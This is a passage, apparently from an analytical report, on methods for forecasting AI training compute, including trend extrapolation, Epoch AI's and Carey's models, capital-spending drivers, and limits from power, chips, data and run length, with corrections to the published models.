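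In this case, a short window protects against a change in the growth rate with little loss of accuracy. Farmer and Lafond, however, found that forecasts of technology costs kept improving as they lengthened the window from 4 years to 16, about as much as they would if growth rates never changed. Their data had clear breaks, but these were not common or large enough to spoil the forecasts on average. For AI compute, the shorter window still seems better because the growth rate has shifted several times since 2010. A forecaster who looks for breaks will also find them in pure noise, so it is best to have some reason for the cut-off date besides the look of the graph.

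If fast growth has to end, the forecaster must put the end into the model and say when it might come. Changing the window of past data used to fit the trend does not help predict a break that has not happened yet.

### Carey's affordability argument

The best-known attempt to date the end of the trend starts from money. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from Amodei and Hernandez's finding, which he gave as a doubling time of 3.5 months, and asked how long anyone could pay for such growth. If compute grows by a orders of magnitude a year and its price falls by p orders of magnitude a year, the bill grows by a − p. The number of years left is then

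log₁₀(largest possible budget / current cost) / (a − p).

Carey put the cost of the largest experiment, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million, and assumed that the price of computation would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He set spending ceilings of $20 billion for private companies, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, and $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's peak share. Companies would then reach their ceiling in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. If specialized hardware made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer, so Carey's full range was 3.5 to 10 years.

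Errors in the dollar figures change the result only slightly because the formula uses the logarithm of the budget. If AlphaGo Zero had actually cost $30 million, the government would have run out of money only about half a year sooner. Carey mistakenly entered 0.97, the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold, instead of 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this shortens each limit by 7% or 8% but doesn't change the conclusion.

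Carey called these figures upper bounds, since growth could stop earlier if AI research disappointed its funders. His post also cites a bolder forecast by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware. Growth at that pace would have taken the largest run above 10²⁸ FLOP by 2023, about a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Compute therefore stopped doubling every 3.5 months well before anyone had spent $20 billion on an experiment. Affordability gives only the latest date by which a trend must end.

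### The reversion-date model

In 2022 Epoch AI built Carey's argument into a full projection, *Projecting compute trends*. Epoch AI assumed that compute for the largest training runs would keep doubling about every 6 months for a while, then return to doubling about every 20 months, which was the pace before deep learning and is roughly that of Moore's law. The projection depends heavily on when that return happens, and Epoch AI drew up three scenarios for the date.

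| Scenario | Price of computation falls tenfold in | Extra time from specialized hardware | Fast trend lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very little | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 years | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 years | 18 years | 0.05 |

These durations are easy to reproduce. With a six-month doubling time and his figures of $10 million and $200 billion, Carey's formula gives 8.3, 9.4 and 12.2 years. Adding zero, three and six years for specialized hardware gives about 8, 12 and 18. Even the bearish case therefore seems to assume that someone will eventually spend $200 billion on a single experiment. With a ceiling of $20 billion, each duration would be two to three years shorter.

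Epoch AI turned each scenario into a probability distribution over possible reversion dates, then took a weighted average of the distributions, known as a linear pool. The weights were its best guesses, and it invited readers to substitute their own. With Epoch AI's weights, the average reversion date was in 2031, a little over nine years after the forecast.

Growth in the model does not switch from fast to slow overnight. At each date t, it uses a weighted geometric mean of the two growth rates, which is the same as a doubling time of

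6ʷ × 20¹⁻ʷ months.

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and declines according to

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(D − 2022)²)),

where D is the reversion date. To produce one path, a computer draws a random sample, with replacement, from the models in each era and refits both growth rates. (Statisticians call this bootstrapping. It shows how much the rates depend on which models happen to be in the data.) It then draws a reversion date from the pool and calculates compute for every later year. Epoch AI repeated this 10,000 times. The median for 2030 was 10^28.67 FLOP, with an interval from 10^26.71 to 10^29.47. The interval stretches much further down than up, because an early reversion can cut growth drastically while a late one merely lets the existing trend run on.

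Epoch AI described w as equal to one half at the reversion date, but the printed equations give e^(−½), or 0.61, when t = D. The doubling time at that date is therefore 9.6 months instead of 11. In the eight-year scenario, w does not reach one half until 9.4 years, which lengthens the fast trend by nearly a fifth. Replacing the 2 in the denominator with 1.44, which is 1/ln 2, would correct the error.

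A more serious problem is that the model, as printed, calculates compute by multiplying the growth rate at date t by all the time since 2022, as if growth had been that slow from the beginning. In the eight-year scenario, this makes compute grow only about 8% a year between 2032 and 2034, even though the slower of the two trends is about 50% a year. The correct method adds up each year's growth at that year's rate.

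Epoch AI's simulation does not seem to have followed the printed equation. The published median rises by 2.77 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2030. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, the printed equation gives 1.3, 2.0 and 2.5 in the three scenarios, while adding up each year's growth gives 2.3, 2.7 and 2.8, which is much closer. The later rows of the published results are harder to explain. From 2050 to 2060 the median rises by 2.84 orders of magnitude, a doubling time of less than 13 months. In the most likely scenario, growth should have slowed to one doubling every 20 months decades earlier. Very long tails in the distributions of reversion dates might partly explain this.

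A sharp switch, with compute doubling every 6 months until the reversion date and every 20 months after it, would be easier to check. All three scenarios have the fast trend lasting until at least 2030, so the weights on them make almost no difference to the 2030 projection, which is mostly trend extrapolation. The weights matter much more for 2040, when the scenarios give total growth since 2022 of 6.6, 8.3 and 10.8 orders of magnitude, and the highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest. The 2040 projection therefore depends mostly on a judgement about how long people will keep paying.

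Epoch AI presented the results as "projections, not predictions". It thought Moore's law might break down, in which case growth after the reversion would be slower than the model assumes. But the model's early projection was too low, since Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was well above the interval for that year.

### How far to trust a long-lived trend

People have announced the end of computing trends many times, and engineers have usually found a way round the obstacle. *Transformative AI and Compute* traces computing performance through mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, each taking over when it became more efficient than the last. Processor speed fell below its old trend around 2005, but AI researchers then moved to graphics chips, whose many parallel units suit neural networks, and AI compute grew faster than before. A forecaster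 who knew only why processors would stall would have predicted AI compute less accurately than one who simply extended its past trend. Experts can also be too pessimistic about other technologies. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast S-shaped growth for solar power and consider even the most aggressive official scenarios too low.

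This record has survivorship bias. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and trends that end within a few years rarely become famous. Farmer and Lafond's sample has a mild form of the same bias. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13% a year, and they judged improvement over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Their results show how well one can forecast a technology that keeps improving, but are less informative about whether a given technology will keep improving.

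Fast growth in AI compute is also hard to sustain because much of it came from higher spending. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* argued that anyone surprised by how fast compute had been growing should conclude that they had overestimated how sustainable the growth was. Moore's law could run for decades without taking a larger share of the economy because it made each unit of computation cheaper, but spending that grows faster than the economy takes up more and more of it. If spending grows 70% a year, as it has at the largest cloud companies, while the economy grows 5%, spending's share of output rises tenfold in less than five years. Starting from 1% of output, spending would exceed total output within ten years.

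This argument is nearly arithmetic, and it rules out the present rate of spending growth as a forecast for the late 2030s. It is much weaker over two or three years, when the share could still triple or quadruple without reaching a hard limit. It also doesn't imply that growth will stop. If spending only kept pace with that economy and chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective a year, the computing power added each year would still grow by about 37% a year, doubling every 27 months. Epoch AI's projection reverts to a faster doubling time of 20 months, so even its slow trend requires either faster progress in chips or spending that keeps outgrowing the economy.

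## Building a forecast from its drivers

A forecast can treat growth in compute as the product of two causes, such as spending that slows to the pace of the economy and chips that keep improving. Other driver-based models include more causes, and in some, the causes affect one another.

### The identities

For any period,

compute additions = spending on chips × computing power per dollar.

The equation is true by definition, because computing power per dollar is just additions divided by spending. A training run has its own version:

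training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × duration × utilization,

where utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilization. Each chip's peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 100 days is 8.6 million seconds, so the run takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

When a quantity is the product of several drivers, its growth factor is the product of theirs, and the logarithms of those factors add. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that computing power in the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The systems' hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so computing power per dollar grew about 1.3-fold. A forecaster can therefore project computing power from the number of chips and the performance of each, or from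 hardware cost and computing power per dollar, depending on which pair is easier to predict.

The split also shows how training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes the fivefold yearly growth in training compute to more chips, better chips and longer runs. A developer can give one run a larger share of its chips, or let it run for longer, but both have limits. In Epoch's central projection, the largest runs start at 100 days and lengthen by 13% a year. Epoch puts the upper limit at about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for more cost-effective chips. At that rate, runs would reach the limit in about eight years.

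Splitting a trend into its drivers changes the forecast only if the analyst has separate information about a driver or expects one to depart from its past rate. If an analyst fits a least-squares line to the logarithm of each driver over the same period, the slopes add up exactly to the slope for the total, so extending every driver at its past rate reproduces the original trend.

### Capital spending in late 2026

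Spending has the best public record of any driver, since listed companies report it every quarter and announce their plans for the year. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Spending, Q3 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
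|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The companies raised their plans by about 14% between January and October, so a forecast based on the January figures would have been too low. Since July, Microsoft has cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

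None of the four companies has given a spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. A trillion would be another record, but it is only 37% above the middle of the 2026 range, so spending would grow about half as fast as in 2026.

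The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion partly reflected a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking TPU systems for sale. Amazon's shortfall looks more persistent. Its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom*.

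If the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, last year's free cash flow will cover less than a quarter of the increase. The rest will have to come from higher earnings, cash reserves or borrowing. Large technology companies have already turned to the bond market, and some of the borrowing happens elsewhere. Meta, for example, is paying for only 20% of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start renting the buildings in 2028 and 2029. But Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, including for equipment and energy. Commitments this large make it unlikely that spending will stop abruptly in 2027, though they do not guarantee that it will keep growing at its recent rate.

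### Checking spending against chips

Growth in spending and in performance per dollar should together roughly explain growth in additions of computing power. A Financial Times count, reported by Tom's Hardware after the first-quarter results, put the four companies' planned spending for 2026 at about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Epoch AI measures performance per dollar by adding up the computing power of 24 kinds of chip sold in each quarter and dividing it by what buyers paid. This measure has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That is faster than the 30% in the opening section's two-driver example, largely because Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived during this short period.

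Multiplying 1.77 by 1.49 gives 2.6, close to the 2.5-fold annual growth in additions measured since 2024. (Epoch's 49% is adjusted for inflation and the spending figures are not, but the unadjusted rate, 45%, also gives 2.6.) The agreement is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks.

Part of this agreement follows from how Epoch AI builds its data. Epoch works out how many chips Nvidia sold from the company's revenue and the price of each chip. Multiplying spending on Nvidia's chips by their performance per dollar therefore gives Epoch's own count of computing power, even if the assumed prices are wrong. Cloud companies' capital spending provides an independent check, and it has grown at about the same pace as chipmakers' sales.

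Capital spending also covers much more than chips. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion of chip purchases worldwide in 2025, less than half of what these four companies alone invested. In the third quarter of 2026, 35% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending went to buildings and the rest to servers and networking. About a third of Amazon's capital spending that quarter was outside its cloud business. If the share going to servers across the four companies had fallen from 70% to 65% in a year, a 77% rise in total spending would have meant only a 64% rise in server spending.

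Memory prices can create another gap. Epoch prices only the chip module, and it uses a single price for most chips throughout. If memory elsewhere in a server became more expensive, a dollar of capital spending would buy less computing power, but Epoch's performance per dollar would stay the same.

At the end of 2025, these four companies and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their capacity was growing faster than everyone else's, so applying their growth rate to the whole market overstates the total. Adding AI developers' own budgets to account for other buyers can count some chips twice. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but if some of that money went to renting machines, a cloud company has already counted those chips in its capital spending.

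Companies pay for a building before they fill it with chips, so part of this year's spending adds computing power only next year. A company that leases a site can add capacity with little capital spending of its own.

The biggest weakness is that performance per dollar improves unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The table shows how much the 2026 result depends on which past rate one uses, with spending up 77% in each case.

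| Assumed growth in performance per dollar | Growth factor of additions |
|---|---|
| 6%, the rate from 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.9 |
| 23%, chips bought in 2024 against 2023 | 2.2 |
| 49%, the average since 2023 | 2.6 |
| 91%, chips bought in 2025 against 2024 | 3.4 |

The same calculation is not very accurate for 2025. Chip spending rose 63% and performance per dollar rose 91%, which implies that additions grew 3.1-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. Some of the difference probably comes from chips that makers had sold but owners had not yet switched on. This kind of check would rule out a claim that additions were growing tenfold a year, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 2.2-fold growth from 3-fold growth.

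### Cotra's projection of affordable compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated an influential driver-based projection in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. For each future year, she multiplied the most anyone might spend on a training run by the FLOP that a dollar would buy. She assumed that this spending ceiling would rise quickly at first and later grow only as fast as the economy. The ceiling therefore shaped the whole path of her forecast, whereas Carey had used one to date the end of a trend.

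Her other driver was algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that achieve the same result with less computation. In her model, it lowered the compute that transformative AI would require. She was very unsure how much that would be, so she gave it a wide probability distribution, drawing partly on estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. For each year, she forecast the probability that affordable compute would exceed required compute.

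Later modellers often put algorithmic progress on the supply side instead. They multiply FLOP by an efficiency factor and call the product effective compute. The arithmetic is equivalent if efficiency improves equally for every task and at every scale. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's technical paper on its economic model of AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given benchmark result has halved every 9 to 16 months. Over eight years, efficiency would grow about 1,600-fold at the faster rate and 64-fold at the slower one, a 25-fold difference from this driver alone. Forecasts of AI capability have to include that uncertainty, but forecasts of chips or electricity can leave it out except where better algorithms change how much compute people want to buy.

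### Epoch's count of large models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the training identity to forecast how many models will exceed regulators' compute thresholds. Epoch first estimates the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the hardware's cost, its performance per dollar and the length of the run. Most models use much less compute, so Epoch takes the distribution of model sizes relative to the largest run from 2010 to 2024 and adjusts it so that a chosen number of models fall within a factor of ten of that run. It then draws as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to release that year, and counts those above the threshold.

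Three of the six inputs vary between scenarios. The other three (performance per dollar, run length and the shape of the distribution) supply the random variation within each scenario.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
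| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative case, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing investment because AI progress disappoints. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP still reaches 61, since a training run of that size no longer requires frontier spending by then. Investment matters more at higher thresholds. The first models above 10²⁸ FLOP appear in 2027 in the aggressive case and in 2029 in the conservative one.

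The median case contains less information about spending than its structure suggests, because Epoch derived investment growth from the compute trend instead of fitting a trend to investment. It divided the 4.6-fold yearly growth in training compute by 1.3 for performance per dollar and about 1.13 for run length, which left roughly 3 for investment. Multiplying the three factors recovers the compute trend, so for the largest run the median is essentially trend extrapolation. The published numbers also do not fit together perfectly. Spending that tripled every year from Epoch's starting point of $3 billion in early 2025 would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028, so the 2030 figure already includes a slowdown.

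That slowdown probably reflects a check that only a driver-based model allows. Epoch added up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need and found the 2030 total unreasonably high, so it cut the largest investment from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median case and from $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Even after the cut, training in the aggressive case would use about 700 gigawatts, while forecasts for all AI in 2030 are around 100 gigawatts. Epoch calls this plausible but unlikely.

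Epoch also used judgement in the aggressive case, where it assumed that 18% of models would be near the frontier, mainly so that the result would match an earlier forecast by its own staff. When it tested its method against past data, it extended the compute trend directly, without using the investment input. The test therefore supports the counting method but provides little evidence about the spending scenarios.

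Kumar and Manning worked in the opposite direction. They projected the world's total AI compute, assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, and divided it among models of different sizes. They expected 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch's median path reaches 80 about a year earlier. The similar results are some reassurance that neither method contains a gross mistake, but both rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so any error in it would affect both.

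### GATE, where spending is a result

In the models so far, the forecaster supplies the path of spending, but GATE calculates it. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner chooses the path that maximizes the value people get from consumption over time, with later consumption discounted.

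Let H be the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and S the effective FLOP that software extracts from each actual one. A unit of effective compute then costs 1/(H × S). Research improves hardware according to

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ,

where R is research spending, θ sets the general productivity of research, λ governs how much extra spending helps, and a positive φ makes each improvement harder than the last. Software follows an equation of the same form. Better software raises the output of every chip already installed, while better hardware affects only new purchases. The faster the planner expands the stock of chips, the more each additional chip costs, which represents strain on the supply chain.

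As effective compute grows, AI can perform a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, and the planner can reinvest part of the gain in more chips. The model can therefore represent how spending depends on what people expect AI to earn, which the simple identities leave out.

With the default settings, however, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best investment in AI for 2025 is about $25 trillion. That is about 60 times what the four big technology companies invested that year, and more than 100 times the world's chip purchases. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and in the model AI eventually does all their tasks. Reaching that point even slightly sooner is worth an enormous sum, so the model's planner spends heavily long before the investment produces much.

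The announcement of the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), called such results unrealistic and advised readers to use the model for qualitative insight. Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's figure for AI investment, which was 24% of world output. They first accounted for companies' inability to capture all the benefits of their own research, but this hardly changed initial investment. They then assumed that investors think it as likely as not that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together the two changes lowered AI investment to about 15% of world output, which is still far above anything observed.

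Much of the remaining gap must come from obstacles the planner does not face. Real companies have to persuade lenders that they will be repaid, and companies cannot tax the whole economy to build a project that benefits everyone. Rivals may copy what they build, governments may restrict it or tax its profits, and tasks that involve physical work may need expensive robots. The model has no interest rates, competing firms or explicit limits on electricity or chip factories. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub recommended adding taxes and subsidies on investment and asked for a better justification of the cost of rapid expansion. He also noted that a race for monopoly profits could push research spending above the planner's level, so adding some of the missing features could raise the figure.

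Potlogea and Ho admit that they do not know which omission matters most, but they still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference seems weak, because if the model is wrong about the returns, that would explain the 60-fold error equally well. The more basic problem for forecasting is that the planner's optimum gives little guidance on whether the big companies will spend $800 billion or $1.2 trillion in 2027, because actual spending depends mostly on the obstacles that GATE omits and on how quickly they ease.

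### When splitting a trend helps

Separating the drivers is most useful when some of them are easier to predict than the total. For example, if the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027 and performance per dollar improves by 45%, additions will double. If their spending again exceeds early expectations by 14%, additions will grow about 2.3-fold. Both results are below the 2.5-fold trend because spending growth appears to be slowing. A fit to past chip sales could not show the slowdown until the chips had shipped. The calculation justifies forecasting slightly below the trend but not abandoning it, because it has all the weaknesses of the consistency check above and the trillion-dollar figure is one analyst's guess.

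Forecasting each driver separately also helps when the drivers are likely to change in different ways. Companies can stop increasing their budgets within a year, while chips that will go on sale in two years are already in development. Two forecasters who split the trend into the same drivers can also see which driver they disagree about.

A forecast built from drivers needs an assumption for each one, and errors in the same direction compound. If an optimist overestimates the yearly growth factors of four drivers by 10% each, the forecast is 46% too high after one year and 4.6 times the correct value after four. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but forecasters who are optimistic about one driver are often optimistic about the others.

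Drivers can also affect one another in ways that simply multiplying them misses. If Nvidia raises its prices by 20% and customers buy the same number of chips, spending rises and performance per dollar falls, but total computing power stays the same. An analyst who updates the spending figure but keeps the old trend in performance per dollar would overestimate computing power by 20%. Heavy investment may also speed up chip design, and faster progress in chips makes long training runs less attractive. Epoch's counts of models leave out both effects.

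Company guidance and announced chips cover only the next two or three years. To forecast the compute stock in 2030, it is probably enough to estimate spending and performance per dollar. Splitting these further is worthwhile only where separate evidence exists for the new parts.

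## Limits on power, chips, data, construction and permission

Even a developer with enough money needs electricity, chips, training data, buildings and government permission. A forecaster can estimate the largest training run or compute stock that each of these would allow, and take the smallest estimate.

### Why the smallest limit is lower than it looks

Suppose power, chips and data each have a 70% chance of allowing a training run of a certain size in 2030. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them allow the run is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that enough power always comes with enough chips and data, the chance stays at 70%.

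The central forecast falls for the same reason. Suppose the median estimate for each of the three limits is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. A forecaster who takes the lowest of the three medians gets 2 × 10²⁹. But if the limits are independent, there is only one chance in eight that all three allow a run that large. They have an even chance of allowing a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than a quarter as large. The correct procedure is to draw a random value for every limit, record the smallest, repeat thousands of times and take the median of the recorded values.

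In practice, limits are usually partly correlated. Investors who spend heavily on chips will probably pay for power plants too, so those two limits tend to rise together.

### Epoch's four limits for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* applied this method in 2024 to the largest training run that would be technically feasible in 2030. The table shows its forecasts, with the midpoint of each range calculated on a logarithmic scale.

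| Limit | Expected supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
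| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ |

Latency limits training because each batch of data must pass through the model's layers in order before the next batch can start. Communication between chips adds a few hundred microseconds per layer. A large enough model with enough data would therefore take too long to train, however many chips the developer had.

By Epoch's estimates, the power available in 2030 could be just enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 5,000 times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.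 Epoch also expected US data centers to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 60 of those for uses other than AI. If the best-supplied company controlled a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have 8 gigawatts.

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would likely be feasible by 2030. It expected power to limit training runs first, and chips next. "Likely" seems a little strong. If the ranges are 80% intervals of bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the chance that each limit would allow such a run is 50% for power, about 80% each for chips and data, and almost 100% for latency. The chance that all four would allow it is then 33% if the limits are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. Epoch's correlations, such as 0.5 between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production, put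 the chance between those two figures. "Likely" may still be justified, because Epoch assumed that nobody would build more power capacity than utilities and analysts were forecasting, although it thought a developer could get much more by paying for new plants three to five years ahead.

### Evidence since 2024

Epoch's power forecast already looks too low. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts about 177 gigawatts of installed US data center capacity at the end of 2029, nearly twice what Epoch expected for 2030. If other uses still take 60 gigawatts, AI gets about 117 gigawatts instead of 30, and the same fractions as before give the largest training run 31 gigawatts.

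However, the split of AI power between uses has also changed. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written with the research institute EPRI, reports that training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third. If a company can put only a third of its capacity into one run, the largest run gets about 13 gigawatts. This is still more than the 2024 figure of 8 gigawatts, and within the 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest runs to draw in 2030. A single site remains harder to supply. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that if the trend in leading AI supercomputers continues to June 2030, the leading machine would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Splitting a run between sites would avoid that problem, and Epoch's 2024 study found that links between data centers were unlikely to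 be the main obstacle.

The evidence on chips is also favourable. Epoch had assumed that production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so the computing power sold would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. The measured factor since 2024 is 2.5, in the upper half of that range. Epoch's low case for the world's stock in 2030 is equivalent to about 60 million H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Owners had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so they would pass 60 million during 2029 even if annual sales never rose above the 13 million sold in 2025. But not all of this stock goes to training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which gives developers a reason to move chips from training to serving customers.

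Latency still looks like a distant limit. Epoch modelled servers with eight closely linked chips and noted that linking more would reduce the delay. Nvidia has since sold racks that link 72 chips.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) judged that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy would probably continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gave for a slowdown were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

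### Training data as a forecast of its own

A forecast of when developers will run out of text depends on the size of today's datasets, their growth rate and the stock of text. Epoch put the largest known dataset in 2024 at about 15 trillion tokens and the indexed web at about 500 trillion after removing duplicates. The stock might be as small as 100 trillion if it includes only already compiled collections, or as large as 3,000 trillion if it includes private data.

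The growth rate follows from the growth of compute. The Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. Together with the six-FLOP rule, this gives training compute of

C = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 D²,

where D is the number of tokens. If compute grows fourfold a year, the dataset doubles. From 15 trillion tokens in mid-2024, doubling every year exhausts a stock of 100 trillion in early 2027, 500 trillion in 2029 and 3,000 trillion in early 2032. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, reached a similar range of 2026 to 2032. A thirtyfold uncertainty in the stock moves the date by only five years, because the dataset grows so fast. Actual datasets have kept up with this pace. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

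Using all 500 trillion tokens once would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The much higher figures in Epoch's range depend on counting other data as well. Epoch illustrated the top of the range with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. It doubled the total to allow for growth by 2030, discarded 80% as poor quality, and assumed the rest would be used ten times, which gives 24 quadrillion. Since compute rises with the square of the data, the tenfold repetition alone raises the limit a hundredfold. Ten passes is a generous assumption, because *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that repeated text was nearly as good as new text for about four passes, after which its value declined. Images are even harder to count, with Epoch's estimates of how much text one image is worth ranging from 2 to 290 tokens.

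Developers can also use models to write training data. Epoch estimated how much compute this would take if the new model were trained with ten times the compute of the older model that writes its data. The new model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and Epoch assumed that the older model would use ten times as much to reason step by step and improve its output. Each usable token would then take 2 × 10 / 3.2, or about 6 FLOP per parameter of the new model, the same as training on it. Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the compute needed for a run, which would delay a trend of fourfold yearly growth by six months. Epoch called this estimate very speculative and left synthetic data out of its ranges. Models trained too heavily on their own output can deteriorate, and the method works best where software can check the result,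 as in mathematics and programming.

Reinforcement learning makes the count of human text even less informative. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Most of the tokens come from the model, and the scarce input is problems with answers that a program can check. But the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that this training may mostly bring out abilities the model already acquired from human text. If so, running out of text would still slow progress in capability, even though developers could keep putting compute into training.

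A forecast of "training data" should specify whether it means distinct human-written tokens, all tokens processed including repeats, or tokens that models generate during training. Only the supply of human-written text has an estimated exhaustion date, around 2029. That supply limits one way of training models, but nobody has shown that it limits training compute as a whole.

### How long a training run can last

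The longest sensible run depends on how fast the field is improving, since a developer who starts earlier has to use the chips, methods and budget of that date. Suppose these improve together by a factor G a year. A run lasting d years then does useful work proportional to

d × G^(−d),

which is largest when d = 1/ln G. If chips improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, better methods halve the compute required every year, and budgets grow by 1.7, then G is 4.4 and the best length is about eight months. If budgets stop growing, G falls to 2.6 and the best length rises to nearly 13 months. Slower progress would therefore lead to longer runs, which would offset part of the slowdown.

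Epoch found that training runs for notable models had become 20% longer each year since 2010. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days to train, and GPT-4 reportedly took about 100. Epoch assumed that runs in 2030 would last two to nine months and thought that runs of more than a year were unlikely. Extending a run from 100 days to eight months would multiply training compute by about 2.4, but developers can make that gain only once. When runs stop getting longer, training compute that had been growing fivefold a year would grow about 4.2-fold a year instead.

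### Lead times

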